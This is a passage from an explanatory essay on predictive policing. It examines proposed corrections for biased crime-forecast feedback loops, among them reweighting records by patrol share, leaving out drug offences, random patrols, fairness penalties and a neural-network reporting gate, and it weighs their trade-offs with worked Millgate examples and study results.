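In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that, if Indianapolis had used the company's software, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team also designed a version that narrowed these gaps but made less accurate forecasts. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The strength of that reason depends on whether officers in the forecast areas mostly deter burglars and robbers or mostly search passers-by. PredPol's customers could have checked by comparing stops with crime in those areas, but the company never sent them the study, which MacDonald described as independent academic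 work.

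## Whether the feedback can be corrected

PredPol never adopted its founders' fairer version, but researchers have proposed several other corrections. Some change the records a model learns from, and others change its training or the patrols. Almost all the tests so far are simulations or forecasts of past crime.

### Discarding records from heavily patrolled districts

If officers spend most of their time in one district, most discovered incidents will come from there, even if crime is the same everywhere. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some records. Suppose an officer in Millgate patrols the north on 90 days out of 100 and the south on the other ten, with a 10% chance of discovering a drug offence on each visit. On average, she records nine offences in the north and one in the south. The correction discards 90% of the northern records and 10% of the southern ones,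 which leaves an average of 0.9 for each district.

This works for any split. If the north gets a share x of visits, and a visit turns up an offence with probability a in the north and b in the south, the expected numbers of records kept per day are

north: x × a × (1 − x)

south: (1 − x) × b × x

Both contain x(1 − x), so the records that remain are in the ratio a to b, however the commander divided the patrols.

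Dividing each count by its district's share of patrols gives the same ratio, since 9 ÷ 0.9 and 1 ÷ 0.1 are both 10. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. Weighting wastes less data than discarding records, which keeps fewer than two of the ten on average.

In the urn model with Oakland's numbers, the correction sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier area instead of all of them, which is about the right split. When the data also included victims' reports, Ensign and colleagues gave full weight to reports from the district the officer had not visited, to make up for the lack of crimes discovered there. They then filtered the records going into their PredPol simulation in the same way, and the patrol shares fluctuated noisily around the correct value. The filter changes only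 the model's input, so a police force could also use it with a neural network, but nobody appears to have tested that.

The correction depends on knowing where officers actually went. Suppose the software assigned the officer to the north 90% of the time, but she went there on only 70 days and spent the other 30 in the south. She would record seven offences in the north and three in the south. Dividing by the assigned shares gives 7.8 and 30, so the south appears to have almost four times as much crime as the north. Tracking devices in patrol cars would solve most of this problem, but Philadelphia's cars had none during its trial.

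Even perfect tracking doesn't show what officers did when they arrived. If they search twice as many people per visit in the south, they will find drugs about twice as often there, and the correction will count this as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries match true crime, and they acknowledge that their solution might not work otherwise.

Correction is even harder in places with few patrols. In the example above, there is a 35% chance that ten visits to the south turn up nothing, and no weight can correct a count of zero. In Millgate, which has 400 squares, a single find in a square patrolled one day in 400 would count as 400 offences. If the commander sends cars only to the top ten squares, the other 390 have no discovered incidents to reweight.

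Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) propose correcting for unobserved cases by giving each one a pessimistic penalty during training, based on the lowest and highest plausible chance of the outcome. They prove that a round of retraining then produces a model within a limited distance of the one that complete data would give. The limit tightens as people observe more cases or narrow the plausible range. In a simulation of lending, the method did almost as well as training on complete data. A police force would have to supply such a range for drug offences in squares its officers never visit. If the force can only put the chance between 0% and 100%, the guarantee is very weak.

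*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes another rival method, PropFair, which Mashiat and colleagues outlined in 2023. They tested it on two beats with crime rates of 0.3 and 0.7 and reported that it came closer to their standard of fairness than the urn method. But it split the ten officers about 4.5 to 5.5, whereas the proportional rule would split them three to seven, so the two teams evidently want different things from a correction.

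### Leaving out offences that police discover

PredPol's developers avoid most of these difficulties by leaving out drug offences, so patrols produce very few of the records that the forecast uses. This correction also requires no patrol logs or new software.

It does nothing about differential reporting, which removed four-fifths of the Usaquén district's hot spots in the Bogotá simulation. A force could divide the reports from each district by the local reporting rate, but it can't work out that rate from its own records and would need a victim survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* uses 1.8 million crime records from 1,058 areas of Mexico City to find areas whose records look unusual compared with those of similar areas. The ranking barely changed when the researchers varied the number of areas in each comparison. That shows the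 method is consistent, but an area with few records could still have either little crime or residents who are reluctant to report it.

Leaving out drug offences also changes only the forecast. Officers whom a burglary forecast sends to Alder Street can still make drug arrests there.

### Random patrols and areas left alone

A force could also collect better data by sending some patrols to random squares. In the *FairSense* simulation by She and colleagues, the amount police learned about places outside the hot spots explained most of the difference between fair and unfair outcomes.

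The cost in burglaries is probably small. In Millgate, the top ten squares have two of the ten burglaries a week, or 0.2 per square, while an average square has 0.025. Suppose patrols deter a fifth of burglaries in the top ten, and that their effect is proportional to the time they spend and to the local burglary rate. An hour in a random square then prevents an eighth as much burglary as an hour in a top-ten square. If the commander moves a tenth of patrol time to random squares, the cost is

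0.1 × 0.4 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.035 burglaries a week

or about two a year in a district with 520.

The bigger drawback is that the patrols would find very little. Suppose Millgate has 100 hours of spare patrol time a week and spends ten of them in random squares. That makes 520 hours a year, or 260 in each half of the district. If officers discover a drug offence every 20 hours, they will find about 13 in each half. For a difference to stand out clearly from chance, one half would need about twice as many as the other. A single square would get 1.3 hours a year, far too little to learn anything about it. In Pittsburgh, 20,000 patrols led to four arrests. If discoveries in Millgate were as rare as those arrests, and visits as short, it would take around 80 years to find 26 offences.

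Officers would also have to look equally hard for drugs wherever they went. If that means stopping people in squares that a computer picked at random, the correction places a new burden on those people.

Police can instead leave some areas out of the programme, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues did in Pittsburgh, where officers received only half of the hot spots each week. The researchers wanted to measure deterrence, but this design also produces records that forecast-led patrols have affected much less. If the patrols cut violent crime by a quarter, they could have prevented about 24 more violent crimes that year in the half of the hot spots that was held back. Had only a tenth been held back, the figure would have been about five. Areas without extra patrols are useful for checking forecasts of burglary or robbery, because victims there still call the police, but not forecasts of drug possession,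 which officers have to find themselves.

Simulations differ on how much crime detection a force loses by spreading out its patrols. She and colleagues found that the fairest set-ups discovered fewer incidents, and that the last small gains in fairness reduced discoveries the most. In the Baltimore simulation, police detected more crime when they were spread more evenly across neighbourhoods. That result follows partly from the simulation's detection formula, in which each extra officer in a neighbourhood adds fewer detections than the one before.

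### Fairness penalties

Another approach changes what the model tries to achieve. Normally, training adjusts a self-exciting model to fit past crimes as closely as possible. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, subtract a penalty for unequal patrols, so that training maximises

fit to past crimes − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₙ)²

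Here pₘ is the share of group m's residents who live in flagged squares on an average day, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. The number χ sets how much equality matters compared with accuracy. If 2% of Black residents and 1% of white residents live in flagged squares, F is 0.01², or 0.0001. The researchers set χ at 100 million, which makes the penalty 10,000.

This version of the model also takes the racial make-up of each square as an input so that it can reduce the penalty. A police force that adopted it would therefore have to use residents' race to decide where to patrol, which would probably invite a lawsuit.

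The team trained the model on crimes in Indianapolis from 2012 and flagged 50 squares a day in 2013, each 300 metres wide. With the penalty, patrol per resident was almost equal for white, Black and Hispanic people for robbery and car theft. For burglary and serious assault, it was still 20% to 35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents. Without the penalty, the prediction accuracy index was 30% to 250% higher, depending on the offence. Both versions flagged the same area, so the fairer version's squares contained 23% to 71% fewer crimes, though still at least six times as many as random squares.

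Many of the flags moved to squares in the city centre. The penalty counts only a square's residents, but many of the people officers meet in a city centre live elsewhere. Equal patrol per resident therefore doesn't guarantee equal stops.

Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, puts the fairness limit in the patrol allocation rather than the forecast. The program picks the places with the most predicted crime, subject to a cap on racial inequality. In a hypothetical example, full equality cut the number of crimes in the chosen places from 30 to 17. Wheeler expects similar losses in many cities and thinks a more realistic goal is not to make existing inequality worse. In practice, a commander can compare the patrol plans with and without the limit and see how much less predicted crime the limited plan covers, whereas a penalty inside the training would leave her with only the final map.

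### A neural network that estimates unreported crime

Wu and Frias-Martinez built their correction into a neural network with two branches. One branch estimates how many crimes will really happen in a census tract the next day, using past crime records and phone data on people's movements. The other, which they call a gate, estimates the share of crimes that enter police records. For property crime, the gate uses poverty and unemployment in the tract and its eight nearest neighbours. For violent crime, it uses poverty and six other census measures, such as the shares of foreign-born residents and single mothers.

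During training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the result with recorded crime:

recorded crime = true crime × reporting rate

To make a forecast, it drops the gate and uses only the estimate of true crime. It flags every tract where that estimate is above the city's average for the day.

Many combinations of crime level and recording rate give the same forecast. A forecast of 0.3 recorded crimes could mean 0.6 crimes with half of them recorded, or 1.2 crimes with a quarter recorded. The training data contain only recorded crime, so they can't show which is right.

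Wu and Frias-Martinez tested the network on 2020 data from four cities. They compared it with the same network without a gate, and with one that had a fairness penalty similar to the one in Indianapolis. These are the F1 scores, where higher is more accurate:

| City | Property crime: no correction / gate / penalty | Violent crime: no correction / gate / penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.403 | 0.410 / 0.366 / 0.372 |
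| Minneapolis | 0.543 / 0.444 / 0.538 | 0.331 / 0.287 / 0.213 |
| Austin | 0.576 / 0.559 / 0.575 | 0.201 / 0.151 / 0.090 |
| Chicago | 0.362 / 0.362 / 0.315 | 0.286 / 0.215 / 0.199 |

For each type of crime, the comparison covered 48 cases, applying four measures of fairness to each of three minority groups in four cities. Compared with no correction, the gate narrowed the gap with white residents by at least 5% in 69% of cases for property crime and 85% for violent crime. The penalty did so in 58% of cases for property crime and 71% for violent crime.

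Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because the F1 score compares the forecasts with recorded crime only.

The gate had a smaller advantage over a simpler network that used only past crime records, without the phone data. It was about as accurate as that network, and fairer in just 58% of cases for property crime and 54% for violent crime. Much of the improvement may therefore be the gate cancelling out a bias that the phone data had added.

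It is also odd that the correction reduced the share of minority residents living in flagged tracts. If poor and minority neighbourhoods report less of their crime, as Wu and Frias-Martinez suppose, a correction should have flagged more of them. The network's design may explain this. If poor tracts have more recorded crime than the first branch predicts, the network can fit the data most easily by giving those tracts a high reporting rate. Its estimates for them then fall when it drops the gate. Dropping the gate may therefore remove any difference in recorded crime that poverty predicts, whether or not the difference has anything to do with reporting.

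Standard corrections mostly failed in a newer test. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted yearly crime rates for the wards of Bristol, England, with a small neural network and three tree-based models. They tried four ways of rebalancing the training data, including giving more weight to some wards. They counted a correction as effective if it cut the difference in error between wards with high and low shares of a racial or religious group by more than 25%. Only three of 64 attempts succeeded when the models trained on 2016 to 2021 and predicted 2022, and six did when the researchers mixed all the years together.

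Removing race and religion from the inputs hardly helped either, because data on pupils and jobs carried much of the same information. Bo and colleagues blame changes in the data over time, such as the pandemic and new rules on free school meals, as well as older inequalities. But their measure is harsh. A model usually makes bigger errors in wards with more crime, so it will look unfair to any group concentrated in a busy city centre. The study also doesn't include patrols, and it reweights by group, so it doesn't test the correction by Ensign and colleagues.

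### When the two aims conflict

Correcting for unreported crime and reducing heavy policing can require opposite changes. Suppose again that victims in Millgate report eight of ten burglaries in the north but only four of ten in the south, which is poorer. If the commander divides 120 patrol hours in proportion to reported burglaries, the south gets 40, and if she corrects for the missing reports, it gets 60. The correction is fairer to burglary victims in the south, but if officers search someone every two hours, it also adds ten searches there each month. If the national rate applies, about seven of those will lead to no further action.

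The same neighbourhood might also have too many drug records because officers have searched it so heavily. Discarding some of those records would move patrols out of the south, while correcting the burglary reports would move them in. Both corrections are arithmetically sound. The burglary correction is meant to help victims who don't call the police, who may be the same people the drug correction is meant to help because police stop them too often.

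A fairness penalty doesn't resolve this conflict, because it makes patrols more equal regardless of why they differ. Mohler and colleagues warn that if minority neighbourhoods really have more victims, their penalty would take police away from those neighbourhoods, and crime there could rise. They consider the penalty reasonable if the difference comes from biased arrests, but they leave it to others to work out which situation a city is in.

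The fairness scores that Wu and Frias-Martinez use have the same problem. One of them improves when a forecast flags fewer tracts with many minority residents. If those residents had been under-reporting crime, an accurate correction would flag more of their tracts, and the score would get worse.

The conflict doesn't arise everywhere, though. In Bogotá, correcting for missing reports would send more police to wealthy Usaquén. In the United States in the 1990s, the same correction would have tended to move patrols away from poor and Black neighbourhoods, because police heard about a larger share of the violence against poor and Black victims. A city therefore needs a local victim survey to know whether it has this conflict.

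Where the conflict is real, changing the response to the forecast might resolve it, though improving the model won't. If the higher burglary estimate for the south leads to new locks instead of officers who search people, residents there get more protection without more stops.

### What police forces have tried

Leaving out offences is the only one of these corrections that police forces have clearly used on purpose. In Pittsburgh, where a neural network chose half of the hot spots, the forecasts covered only serious violent crimes. Fitzpatrick and colleagues explain that reports of these crimes depend less on police presence, and that historical records could otherwise entrench bias against minority communities. But the trial measured crime, so it can't show whether this choice weakened the feedback.

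Philadelphia's software added some randomness to its choice of squares, but only to keep officers from getting bored. No police force appears to have published a test of reweighting, a fairness penalty or a reporting gate in its own patrols.

Even leaving out offences depends on the customer, as PredPol's drug forecasts for Piscataway showed.
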